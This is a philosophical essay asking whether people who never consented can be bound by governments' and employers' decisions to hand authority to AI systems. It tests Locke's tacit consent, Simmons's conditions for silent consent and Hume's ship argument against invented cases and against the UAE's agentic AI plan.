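# Can people who never agreed be bound by decisions to delegate authority to AI?

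## What it means to be bound, and what it means to delegate to AI

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law or the authority of one's state. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anyone has such a duty and what could give rise to it. The difficulty is that most people were born under their government and never agreed to it. John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that people agree silently, by living in a country and enjoying what it offers. Later writers have tried to base the obligation on elections, on fairness among those who share the benefits of a common scheme, on the agreement people would make under better conditions, or on a duty to support just institutions that needs no agreement.

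These theories date from a time when only people gave orders. Governments and employers now let AI systems make some decisions that officials and managers used to make, such as who gets a benefit or who loses a job, often without asking the people affected. It is unclear whether the theories can show that someone who never agreed to this must accept it. Answering that question requires clear definitions of "bound" and "delegate".

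### Three questions inside one word

Suppose an AI system stops a woman's disability benefit and orders her to repay 900 dollars. She believes it has made a mistake.

Whether the agency was allowed to put such a system in charge of her claim is a question about legitimacy, the moral permission to hold and use power over others. Whether she has to pay is a question about obligation. She has an obligation to obey only if the decision itself gives her a duty to pay, even (within limits) when the decision is wrong. If she pays because the agency will otherwise take the money from her wages, she is being prudent, and if she pays because she has checked the figures and found that she owes the money, she is being honest. In neither case is she paying because the decision gave her a duty to. An agency that can create such duties has authority, the moral power to place others under duties by deciding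 or commanding. Consent may also affect whether she has a complaint. If she signed a form last year accepting automated decisions, perhaps the agency now does her no wrong by using one, and she has given up a grievance that her neighbour, who signed nothing, still has.

A right to impose a decision, a duty to obey it and the loss of any complaint about it do not always go together. Police with a valid warrant may search a house even if the householder has no duty to help them find the key. Drivers under a military junta ought to stop at its red lights for the sake of other drivers, but this does not give the junta a right to rule. A boxer who enters the ring cannot complain of being punched, but has no duty to stand still. Express consent, meaning agreement by a deliberate sign such as an oath or a signature, can establish all three at once. Without it, each needs its own argument, and it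 is easy to prove one and claim another. For example, the fact that workers knew about the system when they took the job bears on whether they can complain, but does not obviously show that they must obey.

Social scientists, following Max Weber, often use "legitimacy" in a second sense, to mean that the public believes in an institution's right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that this belief cannot settle the moral question, since the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out. They expect belief to be an even worse guide for automated decisions, because people stop re-examining systems they deal with every day, the systems look objective, and companies keep their workings secret. So a survey finding that claimants trust an automated benefits system would not show whether the agency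 has the right to use it.

### From advice to a handover for good

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system's output settle a matter that a person or public body used to settle. The principal is whoever hands the matter over, such as an executive, an employer or a government. The degrees of delegation are as follows.

- Advice: the system recommends and a person decides.
- Decision with human review: the output takes effect unless a person with the time and the standing to change it does so.
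- Decision without review: the output takes effect and no person looks at the case.
- Irrevocable delegation: those subject to the arrangement, or their representatives, cannot in practice take it back.

Advice is not strictly delegation, but it can come close to it. American courts have used COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool made by Northpointe, to inform decisions about holding defendants before trial. Judges still decide, but Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that Northpointe's chief executive could shift bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. Before such tools, no individual could do that without going through legislatures and courts.

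Irrevocability concerns the arrangement, where the other degrees concern the single decision, so it can attach to any of them. The words "in practice" matter too. A statute may let an agency take its work back long after the agency has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it. (The gradual disempowerment thesis, that people could lose control of their institutions through many small handovers, turns on this possibility.)

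### Why an obedient system leaves the question open

An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants. If engineers achieved this completely, the benefits system would do exactly what the agency's director wants. The claimant would be as subject to the director's wishes as before, but without a caseworker who might refuse an order. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making a system follow given constraints from the normative problem of choosing those constraints. Training a model on people's ratings, or on a written list of principles, addresses the technical problem, but somebody still has to choose the raters or write the list. Critics might object that this choice gives some people illegitimate authority over others, or lets them coerce others illegitimately.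 Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion objection is more promising, but not proven. To argue for democratic control of AI on this ground, a critic would have to show that alignment can really coerce users, that the coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would fix the problem, and that expert choice could not.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the theories easier to test. In each, the AI is intent-aligned and makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, so any remaining objection is to the handover itself.

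In the Benefits Office example, a state agency lets an AI system decide claims without review. The law gives the agency power over claims but does not mention AI. The legislature could end the arrangement next year. Claimants need the money and have no other office to go to.

In the Warehouse, a private employer lets an AI system set shifts, pay and dismissals. The workers signed contracts, some of them before the system arrived, and they can quit. Because the employer is not a state, any duty the workers have to comply is not political obligation in the strict sense, but the employer relies on the same kinds of argument used to defend it.

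In the Charter, a legislature votes by a proper majority to give an AI system the power to make law, on terms that later majorities cannot revoke. The law covers those who voted for the legislature, those who voted against it, and children not yet born. Intent alignment is least reassuring here, because the system keeps serving the wishes of the legislature that set it up, whatever later legislatures want.

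### A real plan: the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is building something like the Benefits Office. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The government's announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The plan came from the Cabinet, on the president's directives. Over the two years the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they carry it out.

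Progress has been more modest than the target. In May the project team was still working out what it required, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In September the Cabinet approved 32 AI advisers that analyse policy and make recommendations to ministers, which counts as advice on the scale above, the state news agency WAM reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). The services already in operation come largely from individual emirates. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists an Abu Dhabi platform that renews certain licences automatically, a trade-licence renewal in Ajman, and Dubai's electricity and water authority, which says it has converted 16 of its 21 services. In late November the Cabinet approved a federal strategy,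 a shared technical platform and a public-facing assistant, Mira, due in March 2027. By then the target had softened. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), half of operations are to move to models "supported by" agentic AI, and an official with a good AI assistant might satisfy that.

Renewals and activations are also the easy part, since the customer wants the outcome. Under a government guide issued in August, agencies should obtain the customer's consent before the system acts, but that consent covers only the transaction. A resident who lets the system renew her licence has not agreed that it may refuse her pension. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, called the plan reckless in a commentary for Project Syndicate. They cite Australia's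 Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and warn that procurement decisions can displace human oversight until nobody answers for the result. Both systems got people's cases badly wrong, so they are weaker evidence about a system that gets them right.

### Does automation need a ground of its own?

Delegating decisions to AI may not raise a new question. If the benefits agency already has the right to decide claims, it may have the right to decide them with whatever tools it likes, and any duty the claimant had to accept its decisions would carry over. Much of the rest depends on whether this is true.

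Stone and Mittelstadt say that often it is not. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Legitimacy holds between particular parties, the people who wield a power and the people subject to it.
2. Someone whose power already has a good ground may go on using it. A company that hires and fires under national law needs no fresh permission for each dismissal.
3. Automation often brings in new decision-makers, such as a vendor whose engineers make choices that amount to policy, or it changes or enlarges the power of the old ones.
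4. A change in the parties or in the power makes a new relation, and a new relation needs its own ground.

Stone and Mittelstadt support this with Lazar's distinction between who holds a power, how they use it and what they use it for. Why Magistrate Smith may set my bail when Joe may not is a "who" question. Notice, consistency and the chance to contest a decision belong under "how", and acceptable aims under "what". Good answers to the "how" and "what" questions do not answer the "who" question. Suppose you are a far better investor than your friend, and you care about her. You would run her finances well, but you have no right to run them. If you did it anyway, she would have what Stone and Mittelstadt call a residual moral complaint, however much money you made her. They allow that good ends can sometimes make illegitimate power permissible overall. For example, the apartheid government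 in South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still better that it enforced the law against murder.

Some philosophers deny that competence leaves the "who" question open, because they think power is legitimate when no feasible alternative would do better. Steingrüber and Baum come close to this view when they write that certainty about the right norms would put us in a position to legitimise authority or coercion. But certainty about what someone should do does not establish what others may make her do. You can be certain that your friend ought to sell her shares and still have no right to sell them for her.

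There is a little experimental evidence on the complaint itself. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which groups divided goods with the help of an algorithm. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting people try other divisions and discuss them did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this to show that people want a voice as well as a good result. Another possible explanation is that trying the alternatives convinced participants that the algorithm had been right. Either way, the study measured how fair people thought the procedure was, not whether it wronged them.

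Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, takes the other side. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in governing AI, arguing, among other things, that such participation meets no demand for legitimation and duplicates existing governance. As Stone and Mittelstadt read him, there is no such demand because AI operates inside systems that are already coercive, or at least does not make their coercion more pervasive. If coercion is what calls for justification, and AI adds none, there is nothing new to justify. On this reasoning, a tax office would not need a referendum to move from paper to computers. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that justification is needed because the relation is new, and it can be new without being more coercive.

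The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Himmelreich also wants existing institutions to change, by making the administration and the executive more democratic. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that insurers, lenders and employers who automate may already have all the legitimacy they need. They still disagree with Himmelreich about when a power counts as the same power. Stone and Mittelstadt's condition for a new power looks too easy to meet, since a reorganised department or a new claims manual also changes how officials decide, and nobody thinks each one needs a fresh mandate. Himmelreich's condition looks too hard to meet, because two agencies could coerce claimants equally while one answers to a minister and a contractor's settings in effect govern the other.

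A better test may be whether people can still tell that the institution is acting within its mandate. Lazar argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can work out whether those governing them have the right to. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet it, because they are so inscrutable. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies a similar idea to public agencies, arguing that they undermine the state's right to govern through law if they automate in ways that weaken reason-giving, participation, documentation and appeal. Its framework is sociological, about what makes the public recognise a government, so it supports the moral claim only indirectly. On this test, a Benefits Office that publishes its rules, gives reasons and hears appeals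 can fairly claim to be the same agency using new tools, but one that has dropped appeals along with its caseworkers cannot. In the Warehouse, the answer depends on what the workers' contracts and the law already let a manager do. Even Himmelreich would probably count the Charter as a new relation, because his argument relies on existing institutions staying in charge.

Where a new ground is needed, there are several candidates. Under tacit consent theory, people actually agree, but through silence, residence or other conduct instead of words. Under a theory based on voting, taking part in an election counts as accepting what the winners go on to do, which might include handing decisions to a machine. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified conditions, such as John Rawls's original position, in which the parties choose principles without knowing their own place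 in society. Under David Estlund's theory of normative consent, authority can bind people as if they had consented when it would have been wrong of them to refuse. Under the fair-play principle, those who benefit from others' restraint in a cooperative scheme owe the same restraint in return. The natural duty of justice requires people to support just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they agreed to do so.

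## When silence or residence counts as consent

Tacit consent would be the most convenient of these grounds for a government. If living somewhere or saying nothing counts as agreement, then an agency that hands its decisions to an AI system already has the agreement of everyone it makes decisions about.

### Locke's argument

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that people are naturally free and that only their own agreement can subject them to a government. He says parents cannot agree on a child's behalf, so a child is born the subject of no country and chooses one on coming of age. But hardly anyone makes this choice aloud, so Locke needed tacit consent. Without it, most people would owe their government no obedience, and a foreigner passing through would owe none either.

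His solution, in sections 119 to 122, goes like this:

1. Only a person's own consent can put her under a government.
2. She can give it by what she does as well as by what she says.
3. Anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, consents by doing so.
4. Everyone inside the borders enjoys some part of the country.
5. So everyone inside the borders has a duty to obey its laws while they are there.

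Locke counts owning land, taking a room for a week, and even "barely travelling freely on the highway" as enjoying a country. He argues that the founders of a state put their land under its government along with themselves, so anyone who later buys or inherits a piece takes it on that condition. He compares people who are merely staying to a guest in someone's house, who has to follow the rules of the house until he leaves.

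For Locke, tacit consent creates a broad but temporary duty. The traveller must obey the same laws as everyone else, but his obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", and a landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and join another country. Someone who consents expressly remains a member unless the government is dissolved or formally expels him. A foreigner who lives his whole life under a government, obeying it and enjoying its protection, does not become a member by doing so. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, finds no good argument in Locke for this difference between tacit and express consent, since people could also expressly agree to something limited.

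If Locke is right, delegation to AI needs no further consent. A resident accepts the country's laws, whatever they are, just by driving on its roads. If one of those laws puts an AI system in charge of disability benefits, she accepts that too.

### What makes silence count

The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), argues that Locke stretched the idea of consent too far. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. You give that right by suitably expressing your intention to do so, and you are then obliged not to interfere when the other person uses it. You can consent insincerely, but not by accident or under a direct threat of serious violence. Someone driving along a highway usually intends to get somewhere and isn't thinking of giving the government any rights, so by this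 definition driving there usually isn't consent.

Silence can still be consent. In Simmons's example, Chairman Jones closes a board meeting by announcing that the next one, which everybody must attend, will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday. He asks if there are any objections, and nobody speaks. The members have now given Jones a right he did not normally have, to move the meeting, and they have an obligation to turn up on Tuesday. Their silence counts because five conditions hold:

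- They know that someone is asking for their consent.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

Without these conditions, people might be silent because they were confused, asleep or afraid. If Jones accepted objections only from members who cut off an arm or did a perfect back handspring, nobody could infer consent from silence. The same would be true if Jones were also the local magistrate and imprisoned anyone who objected. But a member who keeps quiet merely because Jones makes him nervous, or because he wants a lift to the station, has still consented.

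People also often commit themselves without anyone inviting objections. A diner who orders soup has agreed to pay for it, because both the diner and the waiter know what ordering means. Simmons accepts that almost any act can express consent where there is a suitable convention. But he denies that modern states have a convention under which living in a country expresses agreement to its government's authority, and he concludes that consent, spoken or silent, binds only a small minority of citizens in most of these states.

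A state could try to create a convention that staying counts as consent. Dietrich suggests that it could formally ask citizens whether they accept membership, or tell them that it will treat staying as approval of its authority. After that, nobody could claim not to know what staying meant. But citizens would still need a bearable way to leave, and Simmons doubts that most people could have one, since they cannot take their home, family and friends with them.

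### Acts that resemble consent

Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply" it, which don't express an intention to give someone a right. Some of these acts show that a person would have agreed if anyone had asked. Others would be foolish unless she was ready to agree, such as lecturing people at length on why only an idiot would refuse to accept the government. Still others make it wrong for her not to go along, just as if she had agreed. For example, many writers say that a player who joins a baseball game never consents to the umpire's decisions but ought to accept them anyway.

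Using a country's roads and enjoying the protection of its police may be like joining the baseball game. People who do it may owe something in return. But in that case the reason is fairness or gratitude, and whoever relies on it has to defend it as such. (Hanna Pitkin drew a different lesson from the same passages, that for Locke the quality of the government creates the obligation and actual consent hardly matters.)

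The confusion is easy to repeat with AI. Suppose a claimant says in a survey that she prefers the new system to her old caseworker. She would probably have agreed to it, but the agency did not ask her. Approval is an attitude and consent is an act, and one does not require the other. Or suppose she uses the agency's new app and gets her money sooner. She may now owe something to the other people who make the scheme work, but she has not agreed that the system may stop her payments.

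### Consenting to something you do not understand

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that valid consent requires enough knowledge for a well-considered decision, and that automated systems make this hard to achieve. The systems are often proprietary, and people cannot tell when one is deciding about them, so they cannot consent to it. The systems are also complex. A model can have millions of interdependent features, and the available methods of explaining it may give only a partial or simplified picture. To be properly informed, a person arguably also needs to know what data the developers used and how the organisation fits the model into its work. Better disclosure could deal with the secrecy, but Stone and Mittelstadt expect that part of the public will never understand these systems well enough. They add that people often lack reasonable alternatives, and conclude that consent is at best suitable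 for low-stakes systems.

They are right about secrecy, but the argument from complexity would also rule out valid consent to most surgery. A patient can validly consent to a heart operation without being able to follow the procedure or explain how the anaesthetic works. She needs to know roughly what the surgeon will do, how likely it is to help, what could go wrong and what else she could try. By that standard, a claimant needs to know that a machine will decide her claim, how often it makes mistakes in cases like hers, and how she can appeal, but she does not need to understand the model.

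The patient agrees to one operation, whose risks surgeons know from earlier patients, while the claimant agrees to years of decisions by a system that the agency may replace next month. The agency may also want to save money at her expense, whereas the surgeon presumably wants the patient to recover. These are reasons to tell the claimant more than the patient and to ask for her consent again when the system changes substantially, but not to require that she understand how it works inside. If the system stops her benefit and she wants to prove the decision wrong, she may need an explanation, but she would need it whether or not she had consented.

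The patient also seems to be a counterexample to the condition about harmful consequences, since her consent is valid even though she may die if she refuses the operation. But the surgeon did not give her the disease, whereas Chairman Jones would be the one sending objectors to prison. Like the surgeon, a benefits agency did not cause the claimant's disability or make her poor. But the law entitles her to the money, so an agency that pays only people who accept the machine is withholding something it owes her. It is like a surgeon who has a duty to operate but refuses until the patient agrees to something else.

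### The Benefits Office with and without notice

Suppose the agency in the Benefits Office example replaces its caseworkers with the AI system without telling anyone. Claimants keep filing forms and receiving payments. By Locke's test, they have consented because they are in the country.

Now suppose the agency writes to every claimant three months before the change. It explains in plain language what the system will decide, how often it makes mistakes and how to appeal. Claimants have sixty days to keep a human caseworker by ticking a box or making a phone call, and those who do get the same money at the same speed. If a claimant hasn't replied by the deadline, the agency will treat that silence as agreement.

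| Condition | Silent rollout | Notice, deadline and penalty-free refusal |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the agency is asking for her consent | No | Yes, if the letter reached her and she understood it |
| She has time to object and knows how | No | Yes, sixty days |
| She knows when the time ends | No | Yes |
| Objecting is easy | No, she can only drop her claim | Yes, a tick or a phone call |
| Objecting is not very harmful | No, she loses her income | Yes, while the caseworkers are as good and as quick |
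| She is informed | No | Yes by the standard for surgery, but not if she has to understand the model |

The silent rollout meets none of the conditions, but the version with notice can meet all of them, so the theory does not rule out tacit consent to an AI system that makes important decisions. Still, an agency could easily meet most of the conditions and fail to get consent. If it sends the letter and sets the deadline, but claimants can refuse only by giving up the benefit, their silence does not count as consent, even though they know what is happening.

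Even in the better version, some claimants will have moved house, been in hospital, or been unable to read the letter. Like a board member who slept through Jones's question, they have not consented by staying silent, and the agency cannot tell them apart from people who read the letter and were content. An agency that can write to every claimant can also ask each one for a signature, so it has little excuse for relying on silence.

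Claimants may also not always be able to refuse without penalty. If nine in ten stay silent, the agency will be tempted to cut its caseworkers until a human decision takes five months. Objecting would then harm claimants, so the silence of new claimants would no longer show consent. The earlier claimants did consent, but to an arrangement in which a human caseworker was a real alternative.

On Simmons's definition of consent, a claimant who stays silent gives the agency a right to decide her claim by machine and agrees not to interfere. She can no longer complain that no caseworker looked at it. It is less clear whether an order generated by the system obliges her to repay 900 dollars. That depends partly on whether the letter mentioned repayments. She has not given up her right to appeal. Her neighbour who ticked the box has agreed to nothing, and a man who first claims next year will not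 have agreed either, unless the agency asks him too and he doesn't object.

### When nobody can opt out

Chung and Schiff's *AI and the Social Contract* (2025) argues that real governments seldom offer anything like this. It compares AI in government with the theories of Thomas Hobbes, Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick, and finds little support for tacit consent. On its reading, Rousseau rejects tacit consent and Rawls gives it a marginal role. Hobbes treats obedience as acceptance even when people obey to survive. The paper likens this to automated welfare decisions that people cannot refuse without losing support they need. Nozick relies on people's lack of resistance, which may only mean that they had no choice.

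Locke gives the fullest account, but Chung and Schiff think it depends on a realistic chance to leave. They argue that this chance disappears when people cannot take part in society without automated tax filing or digital identity checks. They conclude that living in a place or using a digital service is not enough to bind anyone, especially people with little choice. They also conclude that AI systems rarely come with a meaningful request for consent, express or tacit. They give examples but do not survey the systems in use, so "rarely" is a judgement. They also say that the lack of legitimacy is built into the technology's design, deployment and control. The Benefits Office suggests that deployment matters most, at least for consent, since the same model could run in both versions.

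Where opting out is impractical, Chung and Schiff propose safeguards that come close to meeting the conditions for consent. For example, before a tax authority changes the rules in its AI system, it could give citizens a period to review and challenge the new rules. Taxpayers would then know about the changes and have time to respond. But a taxpayer who challenges a rule and loses still has to live under it. Consulting her may make the rule better or fairer, but she has not agreed to it.

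This difficulty is worse under the Charter, where an AI system makes the law. Unlike a benefits agency, which decides claims one at a time and can keep caseworkers for people who want them, a legislature cannot keep human lawmakers for people who opt out. Anyone who refuses the Charter has to leave the country, so silence could count as consent only from people who could leave without great loss.

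Locke would also limit how long their consent lasts, since he thinks only an express promise makes someone a permanent member. Simmons thinks tacit consent binds no less than express consent. On his view, a person could perhaps agree to something permanent by staying silent, if she was asked clearly and was free to refuse. But she would be agreeing only for herself, so the Charter would still lack the consent of everyone who objected or was born after the deadline.

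## Hume's ship and the cost of leaving

A defender of tacit consent can say that anyone who dislikes the Charter is free to leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave two arguments against treating people who stay as people who have agreed, one about what they believe and the other about what they are able to do. He called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but denied that governments often had it.

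### Thinking that it is up to you

Hume's first argument, in paragraph 23, runs:

1. We can infer consent from the fact that someone stays only if she thinks the matter depends on her choice.
2. People born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth.
3. Someone who thinks this does not think her allegiance depends on her choice.
4. So we cannot infer consent from the fact that such people stay.

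Premise 2 was easier to defend in 1748 than it is now. Hume reported that subjects almost everywhere saw obedience to government much as they saw their duties to their parents, and that in most countries a magistrate would imprison anyone who preached that government rests on consent. Many schools now teach children that it does, and some adults presumably believe it.

Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, rejects the first premise. He thinks it is enough that a person should have known what staying meant. Educated adults know that they submit to a country's laws when they enter it, he argues, and can easily infer that they also submit by remaining at home. But a traveller would know that local law applied to her even if kidnappers had brought her there. She could know this without thinking that it was up to her whether the law applied, and Hume's premise is about whether people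 think they have that choice.

Publicizing an AI system does not solve this problem. If the agency in the Benefits Office example advertised its system on every bus, claimants would still have no reason to think they could choose whether it decided their claims.

### Being able to leave

Hume's second argument, in paragraph 24, would work even on people who believed that staying was a choice:

1. Staying counts as consent only if a person has a free choice to leave.
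2. A poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave.
3. So his staying does not count as consent.

Hume supports the first premise with a comparison. Suppose people carry a man onto a ship while he is asleep, and he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Nobody would say he freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board.

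The problem is both that the man never chose to board and that he cannot get off alive. A passenger with a ticket cannot get off in the middle of the ocean either, but he accepted the captain's authority at the port. So the danger of leaving matters less if a person was free not to enter. Someone born in a country is like the sleeping man, and an immigrant may be more like the passenger.

The philosopher Joseph Tussman replied to Hume that emigration is merely unpleasant, and that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary. Simmons answers that it would be strange to say a prisoner freely chooses to stay in prison just because he could wound himself with a knife badly enough to be moved to a hospital. He accepts that a state could help poor people emigrate, which would solve the problem for Hume's artisan, but not for people who cannot bear to leave their families.

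### The patient, the gunman and the locked room

If Hume meant that nobody can consent when the alternative is death, the surgery patient is a counterexample, and he had already given a similar one. Lecture notes from Pomona College compare the ship with a passage in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), where a dangerously wounded man promises a surgeon a fee and is bound to pay it. Hume thought this was not very different from a promise to a robber. He explained that only the promise to the surgeon is binding because of public convenience, since making people pay surgeons encourages surgeons to help, while making them pay robbers would encourage robbery.

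A better explanation comes from a later debate. The philosopher Harry Beran argued that a state could ask its citizens to consent or leave, and that their consent would bind them. He compared these citizens to a patient who must promise to follow a hospital's rules or die, and to an innocent woman who must hire an expensive lawyer or be convicted of murder. Both promises are binding. Beran reasoned that being able to make such a promise gives people an extra option, and so more freedom.

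George Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, points out that this would also make a promise to a gunman binding. A robber who agrees not to shoot you in return for 10,000 dollars tomorrow has given you an extra option. Klosko explains that the gunman created the danger in order to get the promise, and the hospital did not. The same difference separates the surgeon from Chairman Jones. Klosko calls the condition that the gunman fails "independence". If a hospital's agent infected a patient with a virus that only that hospital could cure, and the patient signed away half his income for life, the promise would not bind him. A state that tells its eighteen-year-olds to consent or emigrate also fails the condition, because it creates their predicament to get their agreement.

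Independence does not cover everything. A surgeon who had nothing to do with the illness might still demand half the patient's income for life, and it is doubtful that she would owe him all of it. But it does explain why the ordinary patient is bound, and it shows that three situations need separating:

- **Refusing has a high cost.** The patient who refuses surgery may die, but nobody operates on her. Her refusal takes effect, so her consent can be valid.
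- **There is no alternative.** If the surgeons will operate whatever she says, they are not relying on her permission. She may be glad of the operation, but her "yes" is not what allows it.
- **The party that gains imposes the cost.** The gunman's victim can refuse, and her refusal will even take effect, since she will not have promised anything. Her promise is still worthless, because he arranged the penalty to get it.

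Puryear thinks a lack of alternatives matters less than Hume's ship example suggests. He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. The man cannot leave, but he stays willingly. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies also stay willingly. He guesses that fewer than ten percent of people in the United States remain only because they cannot leave, though he cites no survey.

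Even if he is right about the number, staying willingly is not the same as agreeing to the terms. Another of Puryear's examples helps to show this. A party host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. Guests who stay owe the money, since they could have avoided the bill by going home. If the host locks the door, a guest who is enjoying himself still stays willingly, but he would get the bill whether he liked the party or not, so his presence no longer shows that he agreed to pay.

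### Ten states

Hume's artisan could not leave in 1748, so his staying did not show consent to the king's officials, and it would not show consent to an AI system either. Simmons adds that nobody can choose to live without a state, and that all states make the same core demands, so people cannot escape taxes or courts by moving.

AI could make a difference to people who can leave. At present, someone who objects to AI systems making binding decisions can hope to find a country where officials still make them. Suppose there are ten states, and Mara lives in the first to delegate such decisions to AI. She objects to the practice no matter who runs it. Each resident of her state could realistically move to three of the other nine, depending on their languages, their work and which states would admit them. Assume that the three vary from person to person, and that the order in which the other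 states delegate is unrelated to where people can go.

A resident has nowhere to go to escape AI rule once all three of her states have delegated. If *k* states have delegated, including Mara's, the share of residents with nowhere to go is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3) / 504.

| States that delegate | States where officials still decide | Residents of Mara's state who cannot reach one |
|---|---|---|
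| 1 | 9 | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 7 | 3 | 24% |
| 8 | 2 | 42% |
| 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

As more states delegate authority to AI, leaving stops being a way to refuse AI rule for some people before others. When seven states have delegated, the government can truthfully say that three others have not, but a quarter of its residents cannot reach any of them. When nine have delegated, two thirds cannot reach the one that remains. These shares would be larger if the remaining states closed their borders in response to new arrivals.

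When all ten have delegated, Mara can still move. She can leave a state whose system she thinks is cruel for one whose system is kinder, and her choice may say something about which government she prefers. It says nothing about whether she accepts decisions by AI, because she will be subject to them wherever she goes. (If every employer has delegated too, she cannot escape them by changing jobs.)

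Her government might compare itself to the surgeon, since it did not make the other nine states delegate and so did not cause the lack of alternatives. But it set up the system she wants to get away from, and it could still give her a human caseworker, whereas the surgeon has no cure to offer without surgery. The comparison would fail completely if the ten states had signed a treaty to delegate together so that objectors would have nowhere to go, since that would be like the surgeon infecting the patient.

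It also matters whether the states can revoke the delegation, because one of them might then go back to human officials, and some people would regain a way out. They would not if all ten states adopted something like the Charter. Locke thought a visitor's duty to obey ended when he left the country, but this is little comfort to someone who crosses the border and comes under the same kind of rule, with no prospect of it ending.

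### Foreigners in the United Arab Emirates

Hume did allow that residence sometimes comes close to consent. In paragraph 27 he says that the "truest tacit consent" of this kind occurs when a foreigner settles in a country and is "beforehand acquainted with the prince, and government, and laws". This person is like the passenger with a ticket, because he chose to come and knew what he was choosing.

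By common estimates, close to nine in ten people in the United Arab Emirates are foreign nationals, so its government might seem to have an unusually good claim to tacit consent for its agentic AI plan.

But many of those residents arrived before the government announced the plan. An accountant who moved to Dubai in 2015, for example, knew that he would have no part in choosing the government and would have to keep renewing his residence permit, but he could not have known that an AI system might one day decide whether to renew it.

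The government could reply that nobody emigrates expecting the law never to change. The accountant accepted a government with the power to make new rules, just as a passenger accepts that the captain may change course. That acceptance covers new fees, online forms and probably the automatic renewals the country has introduced so far. It extends less easily to a case that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe, in which a system refuses to renew a migrant worker's residency because it cannot read his employer's filings, leaving him in effect undocumented. A newcomer in 2015 would have expected that an official could at least look at the papers.

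Someone who moves there now, having read about the plan, is closer to Hume's foreigner. But even if he knows what share of operations is supposed to use AI, he can't tell from that which decisions AI will make about him. He can probably leave more easily than a citizen, since he usually has another country to go back to, but this becomes less true if he stays twenty years and brings up children there.

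So if residence binds anyone in the Emirates to AI decisions, it binds recent arrivals who knew about them, not citizens born there. Hume noticed something similar about ordinary allegiance. A foreigner's allegiance is more voluntary, he says, but princes expect it and rely on it much less than that of people born their subjects. He took this as a sign that people did not really think allegiance rested on consent.

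### A territory for dissenters

One way to answer Hume is to give people somewhere to go. In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Beran proposed that a state could set aside a territory for those who refuse to consent to it. Dietrich includes this among the exit rights a state would owe its citizens before it could treat their staying as consent. In Dietrich's view, they should be free to emigrate, to secede and form a new state, or to live without a state, either in a parallel society or in an area reserved for anarchists.

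Klosko objects that Beran says little about what life in the dissenters' territory would be like. He argues that its residents would have to give up the same things as emigrants do, and would also bear the stigma of living there. Secession would help only people who live among a like-minded group that wants to secede, and who would willingly consent to the new government.

A territory for people who object only to AI rule would be easier to design than one for anarchists. It could have the same laws, taxes and courts as the rest of the country, with human officials making the decisions. In the ten-state example, one such territory in each state would give everyone some alternative, even after all ten had delegated. But the state would still be imposing a heavy burden on people who refused. Mara would have to leave her home to get a decision from a person, when the government could have employed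 that person in her own town.

The remaining question is how much other people must do to give her an alternative. Dietrich describes a socialist who cannot find anyone to join the society he wants. Dietrich thinks the socialist still consents by staying, because the only options that count are those he could have without coercing others. A government might say the same about Mara if nobody wanted to pay for caseworkers. But Mara wants a human to decide her claim, as before, not for other people to live as she does. Whether taxpayers owe her a human decision depends on what they owe claimants in general.

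### A right to a human decision

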